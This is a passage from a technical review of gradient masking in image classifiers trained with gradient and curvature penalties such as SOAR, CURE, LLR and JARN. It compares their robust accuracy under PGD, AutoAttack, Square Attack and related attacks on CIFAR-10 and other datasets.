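Near-zero losses were common in normally trained networks with no penalty. At an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, one CIFAR-10 network had 6.3% robust accuracy under ordinary PGD, but 0.1% when Lee and Chandrakasan retargeted the attack. Retargeting FGSM lowered the robust accuracy of a network trained on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, from 19.8% to 3.4%. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, reduced the effect but did not remove it.

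Saturation can also distort comparisons between networks. Under an ℓ2 PGD attack, a CIFAR-10 network sixteen times as wide as another seemed 10.1 percentage points more robust. The difference fell to 0.4 points once the attack was adjusted to handle near-zero losses and the sharp corners of ReLU activations. Networks trained with different penalty strengths could seem to differ in robustness under a cross-entropy attack for the same reason.

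Lee and Chandrakasan also tested a CIFAR-10 network trained with Ross and Doshi-Velez's loss-gradient penalty. Its robust accuracy under PGD at 4/255 was 12.80% before these corrections and 12.79% after them. For a network with spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input, robust accuracy fell from 7.5% to 2.3%. So a gradient penalty does not always lead to saturation, even though the penalty can reward saturation. Each attack used only nine gradient computations, so the true robust accuracy of the gradient-regularised network could be lower than 12.8%.

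### Why a small gradient alone does not stop an attack

FGSM and ℓ∞ PGD use only the sign of each derivative, and ℓ2 PGD divides the gradient by its length. Making the gradient a hundred million times smaller changes neither the signs nor the direction, so in exact arithmetic these attacks would take the same steps for every row of the table above. A small gradient hinders attacks whose step length depends on the gradient's size. A sign-based attack fails only if the computed gradient is exactly zero, if it points the wrong way, or if following it leads to a local maximum, where the loss is higher than at nearby points but lower than elsewhere within the budget.

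The computed gradient can become exactly zero well before the true gradient is too small to store. The 32-bit floating-point numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. At a multiplier of 10, 1 − p is 2 × 10⁻⁹, so p rounds to exactly 1, and software that then calculates p − 1 gets zero.

In a network with one score per class, this happens gradually. Once the correct class leads by more than about 17 points, its factor in the gradient, $p_c-1$, rounds to zero. The other classes' probabilities stay above zero, so the attack can still use the gradient to raise the wrong scores, but not to lower the correct one. The gradient disappears completely when the lead reaches between 87 and 104 points, depending on how the hardware treats the smallest numbers.

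*Busting the Paper Ballot* describes such a case, in which networks classify whether bubbles on scanned ballot papers have been filled in. For one image, a ResNet-20 produced scores of 49.2 and −48.6, which give the wrong class a probability of about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴³. The paper reports this probability as zero. A 32-bit floating-point number can hold the value with reduced precision, so an exact zero implies that the hardware or software replaced it with zero. 64-bit arithmetic would avoid this zero, but the paper did not test that.

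The paper then reports APGD attacks on two ResNet-20 networks. The attacks used either the cross-entropy loss or the difference between the two scores. One network was trained only on clear examples of filled and empty bubbles, and the other was also trained on borderline marks. The table gives robust accuracy for 1,000 images.

| Training images and attack loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
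|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear marks, cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear marks, score difference | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 50% | 0% |
| Borderline marks added, cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| Borderline marks added, score difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At 255/255 the attacker can replace the whole image, so 100% accuracy means the attack has failed. Accuracy that rises with the budget is also a warning sign, because a larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows. But zero gradients don't show how vulnerable the network is. The network trained on clear marks also resisted the score-difference attack at 8/255, whereas the other network had no robustness.

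In 2020, Lee and Chandrakasan reported gradient masking in classifiers without a defence, although *Busting the Paper Ballot* later claimed to be the first to observe it.

A sign-based attack can fail even when the gradient is not exactly zero. In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) studied label smoothing, which trains a network to be less than fully confident in the correct class. At their strongest setting, the target for a CIFAR-10 image was 25% for the correct class and about 8% for each of the others. To match those probabilities, a network needs to score the correct class only 1.1 points above each of the others, so its scores can stay small.

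Naseer and colleagues combined label smoothing with single-step adversarial training and large random starts. Without smoothing, 20-step PGD reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. With the strongest smoothing, accuracy under the same attack was about 75%, which they regard as false robustness. Small scores alone can't explain the result, because PGD doesn't use the size of the gradient. They argue that the loss becomes smooth only near the training data and the attack gets stuck in local optima. The effect was much weaker when they trained on ten-step attacks, so it depends on the training method.

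Some networks only slow an attack down. Lee and Chandrakasan trained one with weight decay that grew stronger during training. Its robust accuracy was 7.1% under five steps of ℓ2 PGD, compared with 0.1% for a network without regularisation, but fell below 0.1% under 100 steps. Starting PGD in an approximate direction of high curvature reduced robust accuracy from 7.1% to 4.8% with the same number of gradient computations as the five-step attack.

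### Flat at the training input, steep nearby

The flat loss curve with a jump, from the earlier table of loss curves, has a smooth counterpart. Suppose that moving every pixel value a distance δ in some chosen pattern changes the loss to

$$L(\delta)=\frac{5}{1+e^{-1000(\delta-0.02)}} .$$

The loss is almost zero at the image and climbs to nearly 5 around δ = 0.02, well within a budget of 8/255, or 0.031. At δ = 0 the slope is about 0.00001 and the second derivative about 0.01. The second-order expansion predicts a rise of 0.000005 at the edge of the budget, but the true rise is about 5.

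Ma and colleagues pointed out that a second-order expansion can still work if the curvature is measured at the right point. By the mean value theorem, some point between the input and the attacked image makes the expansion exact. In this example, δ ≈ 0.014 is such a point, and the curvature there is about 10,000, a million times as large as at the input. Nobody knows this point in advance, so SOAR's choice of a one-step adversarial point is only a heuristic.

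A finite difference can detect the rise if its step is long enough. The table compares the slope between two points, which Finlay and Oberman penalise, with the change in the gradient, which CURE penalises.

| Step in δ | Change in loss ÷ step | Change in gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.02 | 125 | 1,250 |
| 8/255 | 159 | 0.06 |

Any step that passes the jump changes the loss a lot, but the gradient changes a lot only if the second point lands on the steep part, because the loss is flat again at the top. Comparing the gradients at the image and at the edge of the budget would therefore miss this jump almost entirely.

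Finlay and Oberman's method and SOAR both use steps of 0.01. If δ changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, a step of that size covers less than a hundredth of the distance to the jump, so both methods can detect only a more gradual bend.

This loss incurs very little penalty, but it doesn't stop FGSM. The tiny slope has the correct sign, so FGSM moves the full 8/255 in the right direction and lands where the loss is high. FGSM would fail if the loss dipped slightly before the jump, because the slope would then have the wrong sign. An ℓ2 attack is easier to thwart. If the loss also had a slope of 0.01 in a harmless direction, that direction would dominate the gradient and take up almost the whole step. Flatness at the training point can therefore leave a network vulnerable without masking its gradients, and whether masking occurs depends on the rest of the gradient.

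### Sharp corners in ReLU networks

Although the scores of a ReLU network have a Hessian of zero almost everywhere, the cross-entropy loss generally does not. Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, give the general formula in a study of classifiers that rely on misleading cues. With cross-entropy and scores $z_k$, it becomes

$$\nabla_x^2L=J^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}\big)J+\sum_k(p_k-y_k)\nabla_x^2z_k ,$$

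where J is the Jacobian of the scores and diag(p) has the class probabilities on its diagonal. If the scores are locally linear, the sum on the right vanishes and only the term containing J remains. A penalty on the loss's curvature at a single point therefore still acts on a ReLU network, but as a kind of Jacobian penalty. Its weight shrinks when the network becomes confident, and it contains no information about corners, where the slope changes abruptly.

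Suppose the correct class's lead over the other class in a two-class network is

$$m(\delta)=2-500\max(0,\delta-0.02).$$

The lead is exactly 2 until δ = 0.02, then falls quickly, reaching zero at δ = 0.024 and −3.7 at the edge of an 8/255 budget. At the image, the first and second derivatives of both the scores and the loss are exactly zero, so a margin loss gives the attacker no direction, although it works against saturation.

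Ma and colleagues argued that SOAR can be used with ReLU because a neuron's input is almost never exactly zero, the one point where ReLU has no derivative. They added that SOAR approximates curvature with a gradient difference and never needs the exact Hessian. Both points are correct, but derivatives can exist at the image and still give no information about a corner a short distance away. The gradient difference captures only the corners that its short step crosses.

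Starting the attack at a random point can help. In this one-dimensional example, about 18% of random starts within the budget land beyond the corner. This is much less likely for a real image. If the corner lies in a direction that changes all 3,072 values together, random changes mostly cancel, and a random start typically moves only about 1% of the way to the edge of the budget in that direction, so even many restarts can miss the corner.

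Lee and Chandrakasan instead replaced ReLU with softplus when computing the attack's gradient, but left the classifier unchanged. Softplus has a small positive slope where ReLU is switched off, so the gradient can take into account neurons that a perturbation might activate. In one of their CIFAR-10 networks, an FGSM attack at 8/255 switched 7.7% of the ReLU neurons on or off. It also changed which value was largest, and therefore passed on, in 20.6% of the max-pooling windows.

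Smoothing both operations lowered one SVHN network's accuracy under FGSM from 49.7% to 39.7%, but its accuracy under PGD only from 4.1% to 3.8%. Smoothing typically changed accuracy by about one percentage point under PGD and under FGSM with a random start. In these normally trained networks, corners mainly weakened attacks that take one large step.

### Tests for masking and what a pass leaves open

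Athalye and his co-authors proposed several warning signs of masking: attacks without gradient access beat attacks with it, attacks with no limit on perturbation size leave some images correctly classified, or a larger perturbation budget fails to reduce accuracy. Gomes added another sign, a large gap between the results of one-step and multi-step attacks, and applied these checks to CIFAR-10 networks. The figures below are robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255, except in the unlimited PGD column. SPSA is an attack that uses only the network's outputs. Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation are published variants of adversarial training.

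| Network | FGSM | PGD | Unlimited PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Jacobian penalty, λ = 0.1 | 12% | 4.5% | 0% | 18% | 4% |
| Jacobian penalty, λ = 1 | 18.5% | 13% | 0% | 22% | 10% |
| CURE | 40.5% | 35.5% | 0% | 48% | 33.5% |
| Feature Scatter | 71.5% | 67.5% | 0% | 67% | 39% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 76% | 73.5% | 4% | 73% | 39% |

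Every figure is a multiple of half a percentage point, which suggests that Gomes used only about 200 images, so small differences mean little. The networks with a Jacobian penalty and the CURE network show no clear sign of masking. Increasing the Jacobian penalty tenfold made the network somewhat more robust and widened the gap between PGD and AutoAttack from 0.5 to 3 points. That change is too small to establish that the stronger penalty caused masking.

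A large gap between accuracy under one-step and multi-step attacks shows that the loss bends between the input and the edge of the perturbation budget, but masking is only one possible reason. The ordinary network has a gap of 43 points, yet its gradients are useful enough for PGD to fool it on every image. A small gap does not prove robustness either. Feature Scatter has a gap of only four points, but it loses another 28.5 points under AutoAttack.

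**Score-only attacks** can find adversarial examples when gradients are zero or misleading, but they may miss some because their search is weak. The CURE network kept 48% accuracy under SPSA, a score-only attack, and 35.5% under ordinary PGD. On Feature Scatter, SPSA did no better than PGD and missed many examples that AutoAttack found. Saturation can also hinder score-only attacks if the attacker receives only probabilities and the computer has rounded them to exactly 1 and 0, because most random changes then have no visible effect. Access to the raw scores avoids this problem.

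**Transferred examples**, which the attacker makes on another network, showed clearly that the version of SOAR that applied its penalty at the original images was still vulnerable. It kept 89.2% accuracy under PGD on its own gradients, but only 2.9% on PGD examples from a normally trained network. The improved version, which applies the penalty at a one-step adversarial point, kept 79.3% under the transferred attack and 56.1% under direct PGD. It therefore passed the transfer test, but later margin-loss attacks in the same paper were much more successful.

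A transferred attack can fail because the two networks have different weaknesses, or because the source network masks its gradients. Lee and Chandrakasan found that correcting the attack on a saturated source lowered the target networks' accuracy by about 11 percentage points on average. Naseer and colleagues designed an attack that follows the target network's gradients but uses a second network, trained without masking, to redirect them and rescale the scores.

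**Larger perturbation budgets** are useful mainly for exposing a broken attack. An attacker who can turn any picture plain grey should reduce accuracy to chance or below, so the ballot classifier's 100% accuracy in the table proved that the attack was broken. A fall to chance or below is only weak evidence that gradients aren't masked, because Feature Scatter fell to 0% under unlimited PGD even though it appeared to mask gradients at 8/255.

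Ma and colleagues ran a similar test with a budget equal to the full pixel range. Accuracy fell to 0% for the improved SOAR network, 3.3% for an adversarially trained network and 9.7% for the early SOAR version. They kept the original step size, so the 20 steps could change a pixel value by only 0.16 in total. Most of the damage presumably came from the random start, which had already turned much of the image into noise, so the results are weak evidence about the gradients.

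**Loss plots** show how the loss changes as an attacker moves away from the image. Gomes plotted the loss along the input gradient. In undefended networks it rose quickly and stayed high, and in robust ones it rose only a little. In masked networks it rose sharply near the image and then quickly fell. A plot like this can reveal a bend that misleads a one-step attack, but it covers only one line through a 3,072-dimensional space, and the loss may be much higher in other directions.

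**Masking metrics** are meant to summarise such shapes in a single number. The first one Gomes proposed is the average input-gradient norm, where a large value suggests masking. A saturated network would pass this test because its gradients are tiny. Another metric is the cosine of the angle between the gradient at the image and the direction in which PGD finally moves. A low value indicates that the initial gradient poorly predicts where PGD goes, but a high value may only mean that PGD followed that gradient to a point that isn't adversarial.

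Ma and colleagues counted how many of the gradient's 3,072 entries were non-zero. The average was 1,043 for the early version of SOAR, 3,069 for the improved version and 3,072 for an adversarially trained network. This count detects exact zeros but doesn't show whether the remaining entries point towards an adversarial example.

For small networks, **exact verification** can determine whether any allowed change to an input alters the prediction. Lee and Chandrakasan compared their corrected attacks with exact results for an MNIST network at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4. Robust accuracy was 55.0% under ordinary PGD and 54.1% under the corrected attack, but the true figure was 52.4%. Even on this small network, which its designers had trained to be provably robust, the corrected attack missed adversarial examples for 1.7% of the test images.

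## Which regularised networks proved weaker under stronger attacks?

The strongest evidence against SOAR comes from the paper that introduced it. Ma and colleagues first attacked their networks with PGD on the cross-entropy loss, and SOAR beat every other method they trained on the same architecture. They then ran AutoAttack's four attacks separately, and two of them reversed that ranking.

The table gives the robust accuracy of small ResNet-10s trained on CIFAR-10, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Each figure averages three separately trained networks. FOAR is the paper's name for the first-order penalty, $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$. The targeted attacks aim at each wrong class in turn.

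| Attack | SOAR | FOAR | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.95% | 65.84% | 80.64% |
| FGSM | 67.15% | 36.96% | 50.96% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 56.06% | 32.28% | 42.86% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 54.69% | 31.89% | 42.17% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 53.40% | 31.15% | 41.57% |
| Square Attack | 35.94% | 35.92% | 47.84% |
| Targeted FAB | 20.22% | 27.92% | 39.68% |
| Targeted APGD, margin loss | 18.25% | 27.56% | 38.99% |

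Raising PGD from 20 steps to 1,000 lowered SOAR's robust accuracy by only 1.4 points, and restarting 20-step PGD from 50 random points lowered it by 1.9. Switching APGD from cross-entropy to the targeted margin loss lowered it by 35 points. SOAR was 13 points more accurate than adversarial training under 20-step PGD but 21 points less accurate under the margin attack, where even FOAR did better than SOAR. Targeted FAB, which searches for the smallest successful change instead of maximising a loss, gave almost the same accuracy as the margin attack, so the result doesn't depend on one particular attack.

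Square Attack uses no gradients, so it should normally find fewer adversarial examples than a gradient-based attack. It did find fewer against FOAR and adversarial training. But SOAR's accuracy was 17 points lower under Square Attack than under APGD with cross-entropy, which is one of the warning signs of gradient masking that Athalye and his co-authors listed. SOAR's cross-entropy gradients did not lead APGD to adversarial examples that a random search could find.

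An earlier test in the same paper did not reveal this weakness. Under SimBA, another attack that uses only the network's outputs, SOAR had 68.6% accuracy and adversarial training had 47.3%. Ma and colleagues considered such attacks resistant to masking. But SimBA relies on changes in the network's confidence, and SOAR's networks were so confident that small changes to an image may have had little visible effect on their confidence.

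### The gap widens with the attacker's budget

The next table compares the two APGD attacks at several budgets. For the ℓ2 rows, Ma and colleagues trained the comparison network on ℓ2 attacks. SOAR's bound is the same for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and an ℓ2 budget of 1.74, because its derivation replaces the ℓ∞ region with the ℓ2 region.

| Budget | SOAR, cross-entropy | SOAR, targeted margin | Adversarial training, cross-entropy | Adversarial training, targeted margin |
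|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 63.9% | 52.6% | 62.0% | 60.1% |
| ℓ∞, 6/255 | 58.3% | 33.2% | 51.8% | 49.7% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 53.4% | 18.3% | 41.6% | 39.0% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 64.2% | 53.0% | 60.6% | 58.8% |
| ℓ2, 1.0 | 56.5% | 16.6% | 45.9% | 43.0% |
| ℓ2, 1.74 | 51.4% | 1.0% | 24.6% | 22.0% |

Doubling the ℓ∞ budget reduced SOAR's accuracy under the cross-entropy attack by 10 points and that of adversarial training by 20. Such a slow decline is a mild form of another warning sign of gradient masking, in which a larger budget doesn't reduce accuracy at all. SOAR's accuracy also fell slowly under 100-step PGD, from 60.9% to 56.9% as the ℓ2 budget rose from 1.0 to 1.74, while that of adversarial training fell from 47.5% to 28.1%.

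In the last row of the table, the margin attack broke 99% of images within an ℓ2 ball of radius 1.74. This result is especially damaging because SOAR's derivation is supposed to limit the loss over that region.

Ma and colleagues suggested that SOAR might be weak because it overfits to attacks that use cross-entropy, relies partly on gradient masking, or uses a second-order approximation that is too inaccurate at the full budget. The first two explanations are hard to tell apart, because a network that resists only attacks following the cross-entropy gradient is, by the usual definition, masking that gradient. Overfitting could be how the masking arose, since SOAR penalises the derivatives of the cross-entropy loss at points chosen by a cross-entropy attack.

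An inaccurate approximation would explain why SOAR does better at small perturbation budgets. Under the margin attack, its accuracy was higher than FOAR's at 4/255 (52.6% against 46.9%) but lower at 6/255 and 8/255. Even at 4/255, it was below that of adversarial training. But an inaccurate approximation alone can't explain the 35-point gap between two attacks at 8/255, because both search the same region of the same network.

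The SOAR paper also argues that masking can't account for all of SOAR's gain, because a defence that relied only on masking would fall to 0% accuracy under attacks that don't use gradients, and SOAR kept 35.9% under Square Attack. The conclusion is probably right for ℓ∞ attacks, since an undefended ResNet-10 kept 0.1% under ordinary PGD at 8/255, while SOAR kept 18.3% under the strongest attack tried. But the real gain is much smaller than the Square Attack figure suggests, and 18.3% is only an upper bound because AutoAttack's combined figure could be lower.

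Some of SOAR's other results are less reliable for the same reason. On SVHN it kept 59.0% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 48.9% for TRADES, but the SVHN tests used only FGSM, cross-entropy PGD, SimBA and transferred examples, the same kinds of attack that missed the weakness on CIFAR-10. Ma and colleagues also reported that larger networks benefited more from SOAR, with accuracy under PGD rising from 32.8% for a six-layer network to 56.1% for ResNet-10. Without a margin attack, we can't tell whether the larger networks were more robust or only masked their gradients more.

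### Moving the point where the penalty acts

An earlier form of SOAR masked gradients much more severely. For both SOAR and FOAR, Ma and colleagues compared evaluating the penalty at the original image, at a random point near it, and at a point reached by one step of PGD. In the table, "direct PGD" uses the network's own gradients and "transferred PGD" uses examples made on an undefended network. Confidence is the average probability of the predicted class on unaltered test images.

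| Penalty and point of evaluation | Confidence | Unaltered images | Direct PGD | Transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOAR, original image | 99.99% | 91.7% | 89.2% | 2.9% |
| SOAR, random point | 99.98% | 91.7% | 90.8% | 9.2% |
| SOAR, one-step adversarial point | 97.71% | 88.0% | 56.1% | 79.3% |
| FOAR, original image | Not reported | 74.4% | 23.7% | 68.6% |
| FOAR, random point | Not reported | 74.0% | 24.7% | 69.0% |
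| FOAR, one-step adversarial point | Not reported | 65.8% | 32.3% | 63.6% |

(The paper labels FOAR's last column as PGD with 50 restarts. This must be a mistake, because those figures are far higher than FOAR's accuracy under a single run of PGD. One of them also matches FOAR's transferred accuracy elsewhere in the paper.)

Using a random starting point barely helped SOAR, because the network is almost as confident there as at the original image, so the penalty is almost as weak. Starting from a one-step adversarial point worked much better. The network then passed the transfer test, and Ma and colleagues concluded that the change had solved the masking problem.

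The improved network was still very confident, however, averaging 97.7% on the original images, close to an undefended network. Moving the penalty to one-step adversarial points was meant to apply it where the network was less confident, but by the end of training, average confidence at those points was 97.9%, slightly *higher* than on the original images. The second-order part of the penalty would have been small there, even where the network was confidently wrong.

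This suggests that evaluating the gradient at a different point reduced masking but did not remove it. Exact zeros in the gradient no longer stopped the attack, but the cross-entropy gradient was still a poor guide to nearby adversarial examples.

With FOAR, by contrast, direct PGD was stronger than transferred PGD wherever the penalty had an effect, so these tests give no sign that evaluating a gradient penalty at the original image causes masking. Evaluating it at the one-step point instead raised accuracy under PGD by about nine points and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by the same amount. Ma and colleagues ran the margin attack only on the one-step version, where it reduced accuracy by 3.6 points more than cross-entropy did. Ordinary PGD already exposed most of FOAR's weakness in this experiment.

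### Re-measuring CURE, LLR and a Jacobian method

CURE and LLR did much better in independent tests. Croce and Hein included both in their 2020 evaluation, along with JARN, which Chan and colleagues had proposed in *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (2019). JARN trains the classifier so that its Jacobian looks like a natural training image, rather than trying to make the Jacobian small. Adversarially trained networks tend to have more interpretable gradients, and the idea was that producing such gradients directly might also produce robustness.

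All the networks below classify CIFAR-10 images, and the budget is 8/255. "Claimed" is the robust accuracy in the original paper.

| Network | Unaltered images | Claimed | APGD, cross-entropy | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLR, 40-layer wide ResNet | 86.3% | 52.8% | 55.7% | 60.0% | 52.8% |
| CURE, 28-layer wide ResNet | 83.1% | 41.4% | 41.7% | 47.7% | 38.5% |
| CURE, ResNet-18 | 80.4% | 36.3% | 36.7% | 43.5% | 33.7% |
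| JARN, 34-layer wide ResNet | 93.8% | 15.5% | 2.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial training, 34-layer wide ResNet | 87.1% | 47.0% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |

LLR's claimed figure was accurate to within 0.03 points. Qin and colleagues had already tested the network with an attack that used much more compute than AutoAttack. CURE lost just under three points, about as much as adversarial training. The AutoAttack figure that Gomes reported for a CURE network is close to Croce and Hein's result for the smaller CURE network.

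A three-point drop can have causes other than saturation. Croce and Hein's targeted attack differs from ordinary APGD by using a margin loss and trying every wrong class separately. They also ran an untargeted margin attack, which helps separate the effects of these changes. On the LLR network, APGD with five restarts left accuracy at 55.5% with either loss, and targeting each class lowered it to 52.9%, so the whole drop came from the more thorough search. On the wider CURE network, accuracy was 41.6% with cross-entropy, 40.3% with the margin loss and 38.5% with targeting, so changing the loss had a small effect. On Feature Scatter, which showed signs of masking in Gomes's tests, the corresponding figures were 62.0%, 49.0% and 37.3%.

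Ma and colleagues didn't run the untargeted margin attack on SOAR, so we don't know how much of its 35-point fall came from the change of loss and how much from targeting. Targeting accounted for 12 points of the fall on Feature Scatter and could account for as many on SOAR. Square Attack uses neither targeting nor gradients, and its result on SOAR shows that the cross-entropy result was at least 17 points too high.

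JARN failed for a different reason. The abstract of *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* reports better robust accuracy than standard models on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. Its claim for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was modest, and cross-entropy attacks were enough to disprove it. PGD with 100 steps and a moderate step size reduced accuracy to 1.9%. Only two attacks failed: Square Attack, which left 71.4%, the highest figure for any of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks tested at this budget, and targeted FAB, which left 58.1%. This is the opposite of the pattern in SOAR, and it means that JARN's cross-entropy gradient was useful to the attacker.

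The theory behind gradient penalties gives no reason to expect JARN to work at this budget. To first order, the damage from an attack depends on the size of the input gradient, and a gradient can look like a photograph and still be large. JARN's failure therefore shouldn't count against penalties that reduce the gradient's size, even though its name suggests it is one of them.

### Testing a network and repeating its training

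Croce and Hein got the CURE networks from the method's designers and used a publicly released LLR network. Their results show how robust those particular networks were, but not whether someone else could train an equally robust network with the same method.

Ma and colleagues couldn't reproduce CURE's results with either an open-source implementation or their own code. For LLR, they cite a failed attempt at reproduction by Yang and colleagues in 2020. They don't say how far short these attempts fell, so the results could have been anywhere from a few points below the published figures to no robustness at all. Because the reproductions failed, their comparison with SOAR uses the published figures for CURE and LLR, which were measured on different architectures.

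Training instability is one possible cause. SOAR needed carefully chosen learning rates, and its accuracy collapsed if training continued too long. The ambiguity in CURE's published step size wouldn't explain why existing code failed, though it could mislead someone writing their own version.

Croce and Hein had to retrain JARN using the original authors' code, so part of the fall in robust accuracy from 15.5% to 0.3% could come from differences between the retrained network and the original.

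### Does a stronger penalty cause more masking?

Testing this claim requires several networks that differ only in λ, each attacked with a weak and a strong method. If stronger penalties cause masking, the gap between the two results should grow with λ. Comparing SOAR with FOAR doesn't test this, because the two penalties differ in much more than strength.

Gomes's experiment with the Jacobian penalty comes closest to answering this question. It used three values of the penalty weight λ, and the table gives the results at a perturbation size of 8/255. The final column gives the same comparison on training images.

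| λ | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack | PGD minus AutoAttack | Same gap, training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 77.5% | 12.0% | 4.5% | 4.0% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 71.0% | 15.0% | 9.0% | 6.0% | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 63.5% | 18.5% | 13.0% | 10.0% | 3.0 | 1.5 |

The gap between PGD and AutoAttack grew from the first setting to the second. At the third, it stayed the same on test images and shrank slightly on training images. With about 200 images, each image accounts for 0.5 points, so a 3-point gap is six images. The gap between FGSM and AutoAttack was 8, 9 and 8.5 points, which shows no trend. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose with every increase in λ, while accuracy on unaltered images fell by 14 points.

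Gomes's other measurements are evidence against masking. As the penalty strength λ increased, the cosine between the one-step and multi-step attack directions rose from 0.58 to 0.67, so the first gradient better predicted where PGD would end up. The relative error of a linear approximation to the predicted class's score fell from 1.11 to 0.49.

This evidence is still thin. The paper is a preprint with some of the author's drafting notes left in the text, and this comparison included only three regularised networks. It also used a penalty on the scores, whereas a penalty on the loss gradient can reward saturation, so the strength of that penalty could have a different effect.

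Ross and Doshi-Velez varied the strength of a loss-gradient penalty on SVHN, but measured the effect on robustness only with FGSM. Simon-Gabriel's group varied it on CIFAR-10 and used PGD, but only with very small perturbations. Neither experiment can show whether the gap between weak and strong attacks grows as the penalty gets stronger. Finlay and Oberman's comparison of two values of λ belongs with the networks that stayed robust.

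Ross and Doshi-Velez did notice what happens when the penalty is far too strong. Over-regularised networks tended to have the same input gradient for the log-probability of every class. This can happen only if all those gradients are zero. Because the probabilities always add up to one,

$$\sum_k p_k\,\nabla_x\log p_k=\nabla_x\sum_k p_k=0 ,$$

and if every $\nabla_x\log p_k$ is the same vector, that vector must be zero. Such a network has nearly stopped responding to its input. If this holds throughout the budget, no hidden adversarial examples remain to be found. An extreme penalty can therefore produce a useless classifier instead of a masked one. The earlier logistic-regression example suggests that the outcome may depend on the starting point, since a strong penalty shrinks small weights but can let large ones keep growing.

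When choosing settings for their comparisons, Ma and colleagues varied the penalty strength in TRADES and in MART, a similar method that treats misclassified images separately. With the TRADES penalty at 0.1, accuracy was 41.1% under FGSM and 14.8% under 100-step PGD. At 1 it was 45.6% and 34.6%, and at 15 it was 48.9% and 44.6%. As the penalty grew, the gap shrank from 26 points to 4 for TRADES and from 9 to 6 for MART. These methods train on attacked images, and both attacks used cross-entropy, so the results provide little evidence about penalties on derivatives. They show, however, that strengthening a robustness penalty can make one-step attacks a better guide to robustness.

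SOAR's experiments changed the strength of the penalty and the point where it was applied at the same time. The penalty is multiplied by $(d\varepsilon^2+1)/2$, which is 2.0 for the full budget on CIFAR-10. The one-step version, which masked gradients less, uses only half of the budget. This reduces the factor to 0.88, so its penalty is less than half as strong. The random-point version masked its gradients almost completely. If it also used the halved budget, the weaker penalty can't explain why the one-step version had less masking.

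The order of the penalty doesn't explain the results by itself either. CURE and SOAR both penalise curvature and start from a normally trained network. CURE also measures curvature from the original image, which was disastrous for SOAR, yet CURE lost only three points under AutoAttack. One important difference is the distance over which they compare gradients, which is probably most of the attacker's budget for CURE and only a tiny part of it for SOAR. But the two methods also use different directions, architectures and training schedules, and nobody has changed the distance alone and then run a margin attack.

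First-order penalties can leave only a small gap between attacks. FOAR's gap between cross-entropy and the targeted margin loss was 3.6 points, slightly above the 2.6 points for adversarial training in the same experiment. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) tested its main gradient-norm network with standard AutoAttack and then with an extended version that adds more losses and an untargeted FAB attack. The extra attacks took more than five times as much computation and raised attack success by only 0.08%.

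## Which regularised networks stayed robust under strong attacks?

The best evidence for gradient-norm penalties comes from two experiments. The first, published in 2019, found real but limited robustness under a varied set of attacks. The second, published in 2024, used a much newer architecture and achieved accuracy under AutoAttack within five percentage points of adversarial training.

### Finlay and Oberman's four attacks

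Finlay and Oberman trained a ResNeXt, a residual network with parallel branches, on CIFAR-10 with ReLU activations and the finite-difference version of the squared ℓ1 norm penalty. They then attacked 1,000 randomly chosen images with PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack (which uses a margin loss), LogBarrier (which also searches away from the original image) and the Boundary attack, and kept the smallest successful change for each image. The Boundary attack needs only the predicted class, so useless gradients and saturated probabilities cannot hinder it.

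The table gives the percentage of images misclassified.

| Training | Unaltered images | ℓ∞, 2/255 | ℓ∞, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.36% | 70.82% | 98.94% |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.1 | 6.45% | 24.92% | 70.41% |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 9.02% | 18.47% | 58.69% |
| Adversarial training at 2/255 | 6.17% | 16.80% | 53.90% |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 16.33% | 22.86% | 46.02% |

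With λ = 1, the penalty preserved far more accuracy on unaltered images than adversarial training at 8/255, but its error under 8/255 attacks was 12.7 points higher. Finlay and Oberman put adversarial training's advantage at about five points, but at 8/255 that figure matches only the network adversarially trained at 2/255. That network had a lower error than the λ = 1 network in all three columns. The penalty's advantage was therefore that it took about half as long to train, not that it offered a better compromise between accuracy and robustness.

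On ImageNet, a prediction counted as an error if the correct class was not among the network's five most likely. A squared ℓ2 penalty with λ = 1 reduced the error rate from 90.2% to 52.8% at 2/255, but the rate was still 95.9% at 8/255.

Finlay and Oberman concluded that gradient regularisation does not cause masking, and their tests support this better than most from that time. PGD found the closest adversarial example for most images, so the gradients were useful, and the Carlini–Wagner attack uses the kind of loss that exposed SOAR. A collapse as large as SOAR's therefore seems unlikely. But the tests predate AutoAttack, and a more thorough targeted attack could have lowered robust accuracy by several points. The paper also gives only the combined result of the four attacks, so we can't measure the gap between gradient-based attacks and the others.

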